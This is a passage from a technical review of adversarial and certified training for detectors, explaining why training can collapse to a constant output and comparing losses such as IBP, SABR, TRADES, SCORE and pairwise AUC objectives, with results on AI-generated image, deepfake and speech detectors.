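Certified training minimises a proven bound on the loss, which can favour a constant output at much smaller budgets. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives ranges that are too wide by a factor of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is their tightness. For a two-layer linear detector, IBP therefore allows for a score drop of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\tau$, as if the attacker's budget were $\varepsilon/\tau$. By the argument above, the bound on the loss is at least $\ln 2$ whenever $\varepsilon/\tau$ reaches the largest entry of $\mu$.

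At the start of training, $\tau$ is small. Mao and colleagues calculate that a two-layer linear network with random weights and $n$ hidden units has a tightness of about $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$, or 0.056 for 500 units. In the example with 10,000 features, any detector with this tightness has a bound above $\ln 2$ once the budget exceeds about 0.3/255. Deeper networks have much lower tightness. With six layers and 500 units in each hidden layer, it is at most $0.056^3$, so IBP's ranges are on average at least 5,700 times too wide.

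Training can lower the bound in two ways. It can shrink the weights, which narrows the ranges but also shrinks the difference between the scores of positives and negatives. Mao and colleagues point out that rescaling leaves $\tau$ unchanged, so IBP becomes no more accurate. Training can instead change the signs of the weights. A signal from one input to one output passes through many hidden units, and IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. In such a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights, training can set at most 199 of the 10,000 input–output signs freely.

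The restriction reduces accuracy long before a network becomes constant. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same small network for each. One method, SABR, applies IBP only to a small region around a damaging input rather than to the whole budget.

| Training method | Budget | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
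| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

None of these networks collapsed, since a constant output would be right on only 10% of the photographs. But at 2/255, full IBP training had lower clean and certified accuracy than SABR because it made the bounds tighter than necessary.

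Accuracy also falls on the training images, so overfitting can't explain the loss. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening a seven-layer network raised it steadily, but with diminishing gains. Bounds more precise than IBP's don't solve the problem. Earlier work cited by Mao and colleagues found that they make optimisation harder and generally produce worse networks.

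Practitioners usually deal with the loose early bounds by raising the budget gradually. Gowal and colleagues, for example, began with a budget of zero and the clean loss alone, then slowly increased both the budget and the weight on the worst-case loss. While $\varepsilon$ is small, $\varepsilon/\tau$ can stay below the point at which a constant looks best, so the network can learn to separate the classes. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training with larger budgets produced tighter networks, up to a tightness of 0.98. If $\tau$ rises with $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/\tau$ may never become large enough to cause a collapse. A gradual schedule can't help when the final budget erases the difference between the classes, because the constant is then the true optimum.

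### When optimisation gets stuck

Training can also end in a constant output when a much better detector exists and the worst-case loss is accurate. In the example with 10,000 features, now with a budget of only 1/255, a detector whose weights all have size $c$ and positive sign has a useful score, $w\cdot\mu$, of $200c$. The attacker can lower the score by only about $39c$, so this detector withstands the attack. If training instead starts from weights of size $c$ with random signs, most of the contributions cancel and the useful score is typically about $2c$, while the attacker can still lower the score by about $39c$. Shrinking all the weights then reduces the loss, so training starts by moving towards the constant.

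For a linear detector this is temporary, because its robust loss is convex and gradient descent with suitable step sizes still reaches the minimum. In a network with several layers, however, the gradient for one layer's weights includes the weights of the other layers as factors. If all the weights get close to zero, the gradients do too, and training almost stops. ReLU units can also stop learning, since a unit that outputs zero for every training input receives no gradient.

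Starting from a detector that already works on clean data, keeping a clean loss, or raising the budget slowly can prevent this early shrinkage. If one of these changes produces a good detector at the original budget, the constant output was not the true optimum.

### The collapse of AI-image detectors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, reported the most extensive case of collapse. They used two datasets, each with 360,000 real and 360,000 synthetic pictures. The synthetic pictures came from a single generator, ProGAN, in the first dataset and from eight generators in the second, which was a sample of the GenImage benchmark. The four detectors were CNNSpot, which learns general traces of image generation; UnivFD, which uses the pretrained image encoder CLIP; FreqNet, which analyses high frequencies; and NPR, which analyses relations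 between neighbouring pixels.

They trained each detector with three methods at an ℓ-infinity budget of 8/255. One was standard adversarial training with PGD, another was TRADES, and the third, RAT, also adds random noise to the weights. In 17 of the 24 combinations of detector, dataset and method, clean accuracy ended below 58%. Before this training it had been between 92% and 99.9%. The results on ProGAN show that the failures were of different kinds:

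| Detector | Clean accuracy before | After PGD training: clean / attacked | After TRADES: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.9% | 50.6% / 49.9% | 50.1% / 6.5% |
| UnivFD | 98.8% | 69.6% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 0.0% |
| FreqNet | 95.8% | 57.8% / 45.3% | 50.6% / 8.4% |
| NPR | 95.7% | 51.5% / 51.5% | 51.5% / 16.2% |

The accuracies under attack are for PGD attacks. After PGD training, CNNSpot and NPR behaved almost exactly like constant detectors, which are right half the time with or without an attack. After TRADES training, CNNSpot was no better than guessing on clean pictures, but it wasn't constant, because an attack still changed its answers. UnivFD stayed accurate on clean pictures after TRADES but gained no robustness to PGD. These UnivFD results do not fit Zhang and colleagues' description of performance collapse as universal in their experiments.

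A table of robust accuracies alone would make a collapse to a nearly constant output look like progress. CNNSpot's average accuracy over six attacks rose from 3% to 48% after PGD training on ProGAN, because the detector then gave almost every picture the same answer.

During PGD training, the loss fluctuated around 0.69, the value that a constant output produces. CNNSpot's clean accuracy on ProGAN was still about 51% when the training budget was reduced to 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255. If a constant output were optimal even at 1/255, changes of a single brightness step would have to hide nearly every trace that separates ProGAN's images from photographs. That is possible but seems unlikely, so the optimisation probably got stuck at the smallest budgets. TRADES sometimes lowered the loss slightly, but training stopped early because validation accuracy did not improve. Longer runs might have ended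 differently.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to tell dogs from cats. Training did not collapse, so having two classes is not enough to cause the problem. Dogs and cats differ in large shapes that a faint perturbation leaves intact, while synthetic pictures may differ from photographs only in faint details. The same attacks moved the internal features of ordinarily trained networks further on synthetic-image detection than on dogs and cats, which supports this explanation. But the comparison doesn't show whether the details that distinguish synthetic pictures are too faint for any robust detector to use or just hard to learn.

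### The mutual-information account

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Z$ be a network's features for a clean picture, $\tilde Z$ its features after an attack, and $\Delta Z$ the difference. They argue that

$$I(\tilde Z; Y) \approx I(Z;Y) + I(\Delta Z; Y \mid Z),$$

where $Y$ is the label. The first term on the right is the information in the clean features. The second is what the attacker's change adds for someone who already knows the clean features. In their account, training for high information in attacked features can sacrifice the information in clean ones. On synthetic images, their estimate of $I(Z;Y)$ stayed near zero throughout adversarial training.

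The approximation assumes that the sum $Z + \Delta Z$ contains as much information about the label as $Z$ and $\Delta Z$ do separately. A strong attack violates this assumption. In the example with 10,000 features, if the inputs themselves are the features and the attacker subtracts $\mu$ from positives and adds it to negatives, the attacked features are pure noise and $I(\tilde Z;Y)$ is zero. But the change alone determines the label, so the right-hand side equals $\ln 2$. More generally, because mutual information can't be negative, no attack could reduce the information in the features if the formula held exactly.

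The estimates also need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues approximate $I(Z;Y)$ as the entropy of the labels minus the network's cross-entropy loss. With balanced classes, the entropy is $\ln 2$, so a loss stuck at 0.69 gives an estimate of about zero. The curve therefore shows that training failed but doesn't explain why. The features could still contain information that the final layer doesn't use, and training a new final layer on them would test this. Zhang and colleagues estimate the second term as the clean loss minus the attacked loss. This estimate is negative whenever an attack raises the loss, although true mutual information can't be negative.

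### Correcting attacks without retraining

Because adversarial training failed, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which leaves an ordinary detector unchanged and corrects some of its answers. It works in two steps:

1. TRIM computes the entropy of the detector's output, which is low when the detector is confident. Attacks that use gradients tend to produce extreme confidence, and attacks without gradients often produce high uncertainty. If the entropy is outside a preset range, TRIM reverses the answer.
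2. Otherwise, TRIM randomly transforms the picture, for example by blurring, cropping or mirroring it, and runs the detector again. If the output changes by more than a threshold, TRIM reverses the original answer.

With TRIM, accuracy under attack averaged 92% on ProGAN and 84% on GenImage across the four detectors and six attacks, which was 34 and 29 percentage points higher than with the best competing defence. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points on ProGAN and by 3.4 to 10.1 points on GenImage. CNNSpot with TRIM correctly classified 100% of ProGAN images under PGD but only 98.9% of clean ones, because PGD produces wrong answers with such high confidence that TRIM recognises and reverses them.

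An attacker who knows about TRIM would avoid extreme confidence. Zhang and colleagues tried two gentler attacks: PGD with a budget of 1/255, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that stops once it has barely changed the decision. Averaged over these two attacks, accuracy was 14% to 37% with the entropy check alone, depending on the detector and dataset, and 58% to 91% with full TRIM.

These tests are too weak to establish robustness because neither attack searches for a change that also survives the blurring and cropping. The rule for reversing answers also creates a new weakness. If an attacker alters a synthetic picture so that the detector becomes extremely confident that it is synthetic, the entropy falls below the permitted range and TRIM relabels the picture as real. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this attack. TRIM's results show that common attacks leave detectable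 marks, but an attack designed against the whole procedure might not.

### Detectors that did not collapse

Researchers have more recently trained detectors of synthetic media against attacks without collapse. The clearest example is Tau-Anchor, a detector of AI-generated video. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, tested it on clips of invented politicians and real political footage. Its clean AUC was 0.941. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 77.9% of the untouched synthetic clips and 58.5% under attacks with a budget of 4/255.

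Tau-Anchor's loss includes clean inputs and a term that pushes attacked synthetic clips above the threshold, but this loss was not needed to prevent the collapse. Cakiroglu and colleagues replaced it in turn with three standard adversarial losses, and the clean AUC was 0.935 with Mądry and colleagues' objective, 0.916 with TRADES and 0.905 with MART. Mądry and colleagues' objective produced a working detector even though it has no separate term for clean inputs.

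All of these versions started from an image encoder that had already been trained on attacked images. Cakiroglu and colleagues adjusted only the last 4 of its 32 blocks and the final layer, with a training budget of 4/255. Fine-tuning the same encoder without attacks gave a clean AUC of 0.914 and considerable robustness. Among clips that both this version and Tau-Anchor caught before the attack, 33.3% evaded this version at 4/255, compared with 15.1% for Tau-Anchor. The encoder therefore supplied much of the robustness before the detector's own adversarial training began. But the encoder was not enough on its own, since freezing it and training only a linear final layer gave an AUC of 0.638 on political clips.

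Zhang and colleagues had also tried robust encoders and found little benefit. Their encoders were trained at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, but they tested the detectors with PGD at 8/255, where accuracy was about 3% on ProGAN and 11% on GenImage. Cakiroglu and colleagues used the 4/255 encoder with a linear final layer on a general video benchmark. The resulting detector identified 58.4% of synthetic clips at a budget of 2/255, 33.5% at 4/255 and 1.9% at 8/255. The two sets of results are compatible because this encoder gives useful protection only up to roughly its training budget.

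*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* avoids the collapse in another way. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) trains an encoder so that its features for an attacked picture stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean picture:

$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

A constant encoder does badly on this loss because the original features differ between pictures. The resulting detector lost little performance on clean pictures and did much better under attack.

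Training also worked for detectors of manipulated faces. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five kinds of detector from scratch on 80% clean and 20% attacked images, with an attack budget of 9/255. Average clean AUC was between 94.3% and 95.5%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary training. After PGD training, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 86% to 20%. But Serrano and colleagues made the test attacks against the original detectors, not the retrained ones. Their results show that detectors can learn from a fixed mixture of clean and attacked images, which is easier than withstanding an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

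Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, attacked the retrained detectors directly. The attacker passes fake speech through one short audio filter tuned to make the detector classify it as real. Training kept a loss on unfiltered speech and added eight filters, continually updated to fool the current detector. Under attack, retraining lowered the equal error rate, the rate at which false alarms and misses are equally common, from 14.0% to 6.9%. On untouched speech, the rate rose by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the test set. A constant detector would have an error rate of 50%, so the retrained detectors lost some accuracy on untouched speech but did not collapse to a constant output.

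Alavi also found that the choice of when to stop training had a larger effect than any change to the training method. Alavi saved a copy of the model after each pass through the data, then chose among the copies using fake speech from systems absent from the training data. An ordinary detector chosen this way had an error rate of 18.3% under attack, about the same as the 19.5% for worst-case filters. The early stopping in Zhang and colleagues' TRADES runs therefore matters more, because an unsuitable stopping rule can hide how well a training method could have performed.

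None of these studies shows why its results differ from Zhang and colleagues', because the data, starting weights, budgets and attacks all changed. They do show that adversarial training does not always collapse on synthetic media. The strongest evidence favours starting from robust features, so that training improves a working detector instead of having to find one under attack.

### How to recognise a collapse

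The easiest warning sign is a loss that stays at the value of the best constant. With equally common classes this is $\ln 2$, but with a share $\pi$ of positives it is

$$-\pi\ln\pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi).$$

For 100 malicious files among 10,100, the best constant output has a loss of only 0.056. An engineer who expected collapse to appear at 0.693 would mistake this for excellent training. Weighting the classes differently changes the value, so one should calculate it for the loss in use. Recording the clean loss separately also helps, because a detector that still works on clean data can have a high worst-case loss.

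Histograms of the clean scores show whether the detector still separates the classes. In Zhang and colleagues' collapsed detector, real and synthetic pictures had almost identical scores. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a detector with low accuracy may still rank inputs well and only need a new threshold. If the histograms overlap completely and the AUC is about 0.5, no threshold will help. Counting how often each output occurs is also useful, and can show when a model never uses its abstain class.

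A failed gradient-based attack is a poor test of a detector, because a detector with constant output has zero gradient everywhere. Detectors that respond to their inputs can also have zero gradient almost everywhere. For example, some video detectors read motion vectors, which record where each block of a frame best matches the previous frame. A very small change to the video usually leaves the best match the same, but the second-best match is often nearly as good, so a slightly larger change can switch between them. Cakiroglu and colleagues searched for such changes by running the video compression program itself. One detector's true positive rate on a general benchmark fell from 78.0% to 7.3% at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

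Several checks can expose misleading robustness of this kind:

- Run an attack that needs only scores, not gradients.
- Raise the budget until the attack ought to succeed. Against Tau-Anchor, PGD succeeded on 97% of clips at 16/255 and on all of them at 32/255, so its gradients were informative. Against a constant, no budget would be enough.
- Compare a direct attack with one that someone prepared against another detector. The direct attack should do more damage, as it did against all twelve versions of Alavi's filter-trained detectors.

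Once a collapse is certain, the losses help to identify its cause. If the proven bound on worst-case loss is near the loss of a constant output, but the loss under strong attacks is far lower, the bound is probably too loose. If any detector has a proven worst-case loss below that of the constant on the same distribution and budget, the constant can't be the true optimum. If neither holds, one can restart from a detector that works on clean data and raise the budget slowly. Success shows that the original optimisation was stuck, but another failure doesn't settle whether a robust detector exists at that budget.

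## Loss functions that balance clean and worst-case performance

Besides restarting from a detector that works on clean data, a collapse can be avoided by changing the loss, usually by keeping a clean term beside the worst-case one or by replacing a bound that is too loose. A constant detector is again a useful check, because training can only favor a working detector if its loss is lower than the constant detector's.

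### TRADES

The best-known loss with a clean term is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It builds on their split of robust risk, which in symbols is:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \underbrace{\Pr[f(x)\neq y]}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{\Pr[f(x)=y,\ \text{but some } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \text{ gives } f(x+\delta)\neq y]}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

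"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the conflict between natural error and robust error with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose true label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels has a natural error of 0. But every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a switch, so an attacker who can shift inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ can flip every decision, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

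TRADES replaces both errors with a smooth loss $\varphi$, such as the logistic loss:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(y\,s(x)\big) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(s(x)\,s(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term is small when the clean score has the correct sign. The second is small when the clean and attacked scores have the same sign and are large. The second term does not contain the true label, so a large enough constant score, positive or negative, brings it arbitrarily close to zero. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* rejects consistency on its own as a definition of robustness for the same reason. Only the clean term makes the detector distinguish the classes. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example with switching labels, the solution approaches the always-positive classifier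 as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and the label-following classifier as $\lambda$ grows.

Even with the clean term, a detector can collapse to a constant output. In a common variant, the second term is a weight $\beta$ times the difference between the output probabilities for the clean and the attacked input, which is zero for any constant. With balanced classes, the best constant then has a total loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A working detector with a clean loss of 0.10 and an average difference of 0.15 would have a total loss of 0.25 at $\beta = 1$ but 1.00 at $\beta = 6$, and the constant would have the lower loss once $\beta$ exceeds about 4. On the malware files, where the best constant has a loss of only 0.056, a much smaller difference would be enough to give the constant the lower loss.

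Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the robust error that resembles this loss. The bound transforms the clean term in a way that depends on $\varphi$. The training loss omits this transformation for simplicity and uses $\lambda$ to compensate, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low robust error. In practice, the method performed well for its time, reaching a robust accuracy of about 57% in a setting where the defences in an earlier survey had reached at most 47%. It also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

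### When the true label changes within the budget

In the example with switching labels, the attacker moves an input to a place where a different label is correct, but the robust risk still demands the original answer. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this demand is one of the main causes of the trade-off. Let $p(\cdot|x)$ be the true probabilities of the labels at $x$, and $q(\cdot|x)$ the model's. The usual robust error compares the model's answer at the attacked input with the truth at the original one:

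$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ ranges over the inputs within the budget, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares both at the attacked input:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x')\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

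Suppose half of the inputs have a 90% chance of being positive and the rest a 10% chance, and an attacker can always move an input from one group to the other. Under the usual definition of robust error, a model that predicts these probabilities perfectly has an error of 1.76, while a constant prediction of 50% scores better, with an error of 0.37. Under SCORE, the perfect model has an error of 0 and the constant prediction still has an error of 0.37.

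Minimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the input, and estimates of this were too noisy to use. Pang and colleagues instead replace KL with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Writing $R$ for the usual robust error under that distance, they obtain

$$|R - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R + C,$$

where $C$ is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing $R$ helps until it reaches $C$. Below $C$, further reductions force SCORE up again, because the model has become smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional experiment with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE fell for about the first 100 training steps and then rose while $R$ kept falling. Nobody can compute $C$ for real photographs, so it can't serve as a stopping rule there. The practical recipe is to replace KL with the squared difference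 between the probabilities in existing methods. With a million additional generated images, models trained this way ranked at or near the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers.

Whether the new definition suits a detector depends on whether an attack changes the true label. It fits handwritten digits altered so that people no longer read them as the original digit. It fits malware poorly, because a malicious program padded to resemble benign software is still malicious. In the example with one strong and 10,000 weak features, a classifier that knows the true probabilities has a SCORE of exactly zero, but since its clean accuracy is at least 99.8%, its accuracy under attack can't exceed about 3%. SCORE removes the conflict in that case by counting the attacker's result as correct.

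### Softer bounds in certified training

The oldest remedy for the loose bounds of interval bound propagation (IBP) is a weighted sum of the clean loss and the IBP bound:

$$\kappa\,L(x) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}(x;\varepsilon).$$

Here $L_{\text{IBP}}(x;\varepsilon)$ bounds the loss over a box that extends $\varepsilon$ from $x$ along each coordinate. In the gradual schedule described earlier, $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls. A larger final $\kappa$ protects clean accuracy but does not tighten the bound, which still covers the whole budget.

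The loss for SABR, with its small box around a damaging input, is

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le (1-\rho)\varepsilon} L_{\text{IBP}}(x+\delta;\,\rho\varepsilon).$$

The fraction $\rho$ sets the size of the small box. At $\rho = 1$ the loss is ordinary IBP, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. The search leaves a margin of $\rho\varepsilon$ so that the small box stays inside the budget.

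MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), keeps the full box but mixes the bound with the loss on an attacked input:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

A close relative, CC-IBP, mixes the scores first and then computes the loss. The small two-input detector from earlier shows how the methods compare. At a budget of 0.3 its lowest true score is 0.4, while IBP allows for −0.2. With $\rho$ and $\alpha$ both set to one third, and the logistic loss, the results are:

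| Method | Worst score used in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| SABR | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| CC-IBP | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.4 and −0.2, with the losses mixed | 0.608 |
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.798 |

SABR and CC-IBP agree here only because the score is linear near this input. *Expressive Losses* proves that the MTL-IBP loss is at least as large as the CC-IBP loss when the underlying loss is convex.

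None of the three softer losses is a valid bound. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) notes this for SABR, whose small box can miss the worst input. The guarantee has to come from a separate verifier after training. That verifier can use a much slower and more precise calculation than IBP, so the network only needs to be easy enough for it to verify.

*Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, reported higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier certified training methods on all the usual benchmarks. The main exception was SortNet, an architecture with a built-in limit on its Lipschitz constant, which performed well at large perturbation budgets.

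### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial training gives better clean accuracy than certified training, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about the resulting networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses such a network as a teacher for a certified one. The student has the same architecture, and its loss has an additional term that approximates

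$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|h(x+\delta) - h_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ is the list of values just before the final layer. The student's features on an attacked image should therefore match the teacher's features on the clean one. A constant student does badly on this term, as a constant encoder did on the similar loss for AI-generated images. The exact maximum is too hard to compute, so De Palma mixes attacked features with IBP limits on the features in the same proportion $\alpha$ as in CC-IBP.

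On the CIFAR-10 photographs at a budget of 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.2%, with no clear change in certified accuracy. A teacher without adversarial training gave worse results. A comparison of teachers and students shows how much clean accuracy the proofs still cost:

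| Budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The teacher at 2/255 withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 73% of images, but the verifier could prove robustness for barely 1%, even with up to ten minutes per image. Most of the performance the student gives up therefore goes toward making its robustness provable rather than improving its resistance to known attacks, so an operator who doesn't need proofs would choose the teacher.

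### Losses for ranking

If a detector's AUROC matters more than its accuracy, training can target the ranking directly. Replacing AUROC's count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth loss $\ell$ on the difference of the two scores gives

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n^+n^-}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}\sum_{j=1}^{n^-}\ell\big(s(x_i^+) - s(x_j^-)\big).$$

A common choice is $\ell(t) = (1-t)^2$, which is zero when a positive scores exactly 1 higher than a negative. In the adversarial version, an attacker can change every input within the budget to make the summed loss as large as possible.

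An attack designed to lower accuracy is a poor substitute for one designed to lower AUC. *AdAUC* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attack on accuracy lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. However, attacking the pairwise AUC loss takes a lot of computation, because the best change to one positive example depends on all the negatives.

With the squared loss, the pairs can be separated. Let $a$ and $b$ be the mean scores of the positives and the negatives. The difference $t$ over all pairs has mean $a - b$, and its variance is the sum of the two classes' variances, so

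$$L_{\text{pair}} = (1-a+b)^2 + \text{Var}(s^+) + \text{Var}(s^-).$$

Each variance is an average over single inputs once $a$ and $b$ are fixed. The remaining square equals $1 + \max_u\,[2(1+u)(b-a) - u^2]$, which is also an average over single inputs when $u$ is fixed. Hou and colleagues treat $a$, $b$ and $u$ as extra parameters and update them along with the network. They add a term that, under certain assumptions, lets them attack each input separately. They gradually strengthen the attacks during training.

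They tested the method on image sets with about one positive for every nine negatives. The attacked results below are for PGD with 20 steps:

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean AUC | Attacked | MNIST digits: clean AUC | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no attacks | 0.726 | 0.004 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Cross-entropy, adversarial | 0.683 | 0.432 | 0.955 | 0.882 |
| Pairwise, no attacks | 0.789 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.391 |
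| Pairwise, adversarial | 0.753 | 0.528 | 0.985 | 0.932 |

Pairwise adversarial training beat cross-entropy adversarial training on both measures, but its AUC under attack on CIFAR-10 was barely above the 0.5 of a constant detector. On CIFAR-100 it was only 0.407, which is worse than a constant detector. AutoAttack often left a slightly higher AUC than PGD, perhaps because it optimizes for wrong decisions rather than wrong rankings. The true worst-case AUC may therefore be lower than these numbers.

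### When a constant minimises a pairwise loss

The margin determines whether a pairwise loss penalizes a detector that gives every input the same score. For such a detector, the score difference $t$ is 0 for every pair. Its loss is therefore 0, the best possible value, under $\max(0,-t)$, which has no margin, and 1 under the squared hinge loss, $\ell(t) = \max(0, 1-t)^2$.

For a given score, let $t^*$ be the smallest difference between a positive example's score and a negative example's score that an attacker can produce by lowering the first and raising the second. If the classes stay separable under attack, there is a score and a single $g > 0$ such that $t^* \ge g$ for every pair. Dividing that score by $g$ makes every $t^*$ at least 1, so the loss falls to 0 and the constant score can't be optimal.

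Full separation isn't even necessary. If the average of $t^*$ is some positive number $m$, multiplying the score by a small $c$ gives a loss of about $1 - 2cm$, which is already below 1. Conversely, if no score keeps a positive average, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t^*)] \ge \ell(\mathbb{E}[t^*]) \ge \ell(0) = 1,$$

and the constant is optimal. In the example with 10,000 equally weak features, a linear score keeps a positive average only at budgets below 0.02, or about 5/255. A pairwise loss would therefore not have prevented the collapse at 8/255.

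Unlike the error rate, the pairwise loss does not favour a constant score just because positives are rare. In the earlier one-dimensional example with 10% positives and a budget of 0.9, the rule with the lowest robust error almost never raised an alarm. The average worst-case difference in that example is still $2(1-0.9) = 0.2$, so the squared hinge loss is minimised by an informative score.

Some limits on the attacker can bring the constant back, though. *DRAUC* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) limits the average squared distance that the inputs move, rather than each input's own movement. Suppose one positive scores 0.99 and 99 negatives score 0.01, under a single shared budget. Moving all of them to 0.0198 makes every pair a tie, yet the average squared movement is only about 0.0095, because nearly all of it falls on the single positive. A detector would learn nothing from training against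 this attack, so *DRAUC* gives each class its own budget. With 0.0095 for each class, the positive can fall only to about 0.89 and the negatives can rise only to about 0.11.

Training can also stall when the constant is not optimal. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training without attacks and described regions where many pairs are badly misranked but their gradients largely cancel. Progress then depends on random variation between batches. With $B$ positives and $B$ negatives per batch, the variance in the useful direction can shrink from order $1/B$ to order $1/B^2$. In a simulation, 76% of runs escaped such a region with the larger variance and 3% with the smaller.

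Chen and colleagues recommend the squared hinge loss because it gives no weight to pairs that already meet the margin and more weight to worse errors. They also suggest starting with cross-entropy, which looks more promising for a nearly constant detector. The differences within such a detector's pairs are all close to zero, so the squared hinge loss weights the pairs almost equally.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

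Instead of asking one network to be both accurate and robust, one can train two and combine them. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average the class probabilities of a standard model $g$ and a robust model $h$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x) \quad \text{for each class } i.$$

Suppose that $\alpha \ge 1/2$ and that everywhere within a radius $r$ of $x$, the robust model predicts the same class, with a probability at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than that of any other class. The mixture then predicts that class throughout the radius. In the worst case, the standard model assigns probability 1 to another class and 0 to the predicted one, which adds $1-\alpha$ to the other class's probability in the mixture. The robust model adds at least $\alpha \cdot (1-\alpha)/\alpha = 1-\alpha$ more to the predicted class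 than to the other, so the predicted class's probability is still at least as high.

The required lead is 0.67 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.8$. If the certificate comes from a Lipschitz bound and the robust model's lead at $x$ is 0.9, mixing with $\alpha = 0.6$ reduces the certified radius to about 26% of the robust model's own.

The method works because robust models tend to be more confident when they classify attacked images correctly than when they misclassify clean ones. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255, the robust model's average confidence margin was 0.77 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. The standard model's average margin on clean images it classified correctly was 0.98, so it could often correct the robust model's errors on clean images. As $\alpha$ passed one half, accuracy under an attack on the whole mixture rose from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds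 of the robust model's accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy fell only slowly as $\alpha$ increased further.

The certified results were less favourable. Bai and colleagues compared a mixture with a smoothed model that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. The mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones with Lipschitz certificates, but the smoothed model certified more with the tighter smoothing certificates. If the robust model always predicts "harmless" with full confidence, every mixture with $\alpha$ above one half also always predicts "harmless".

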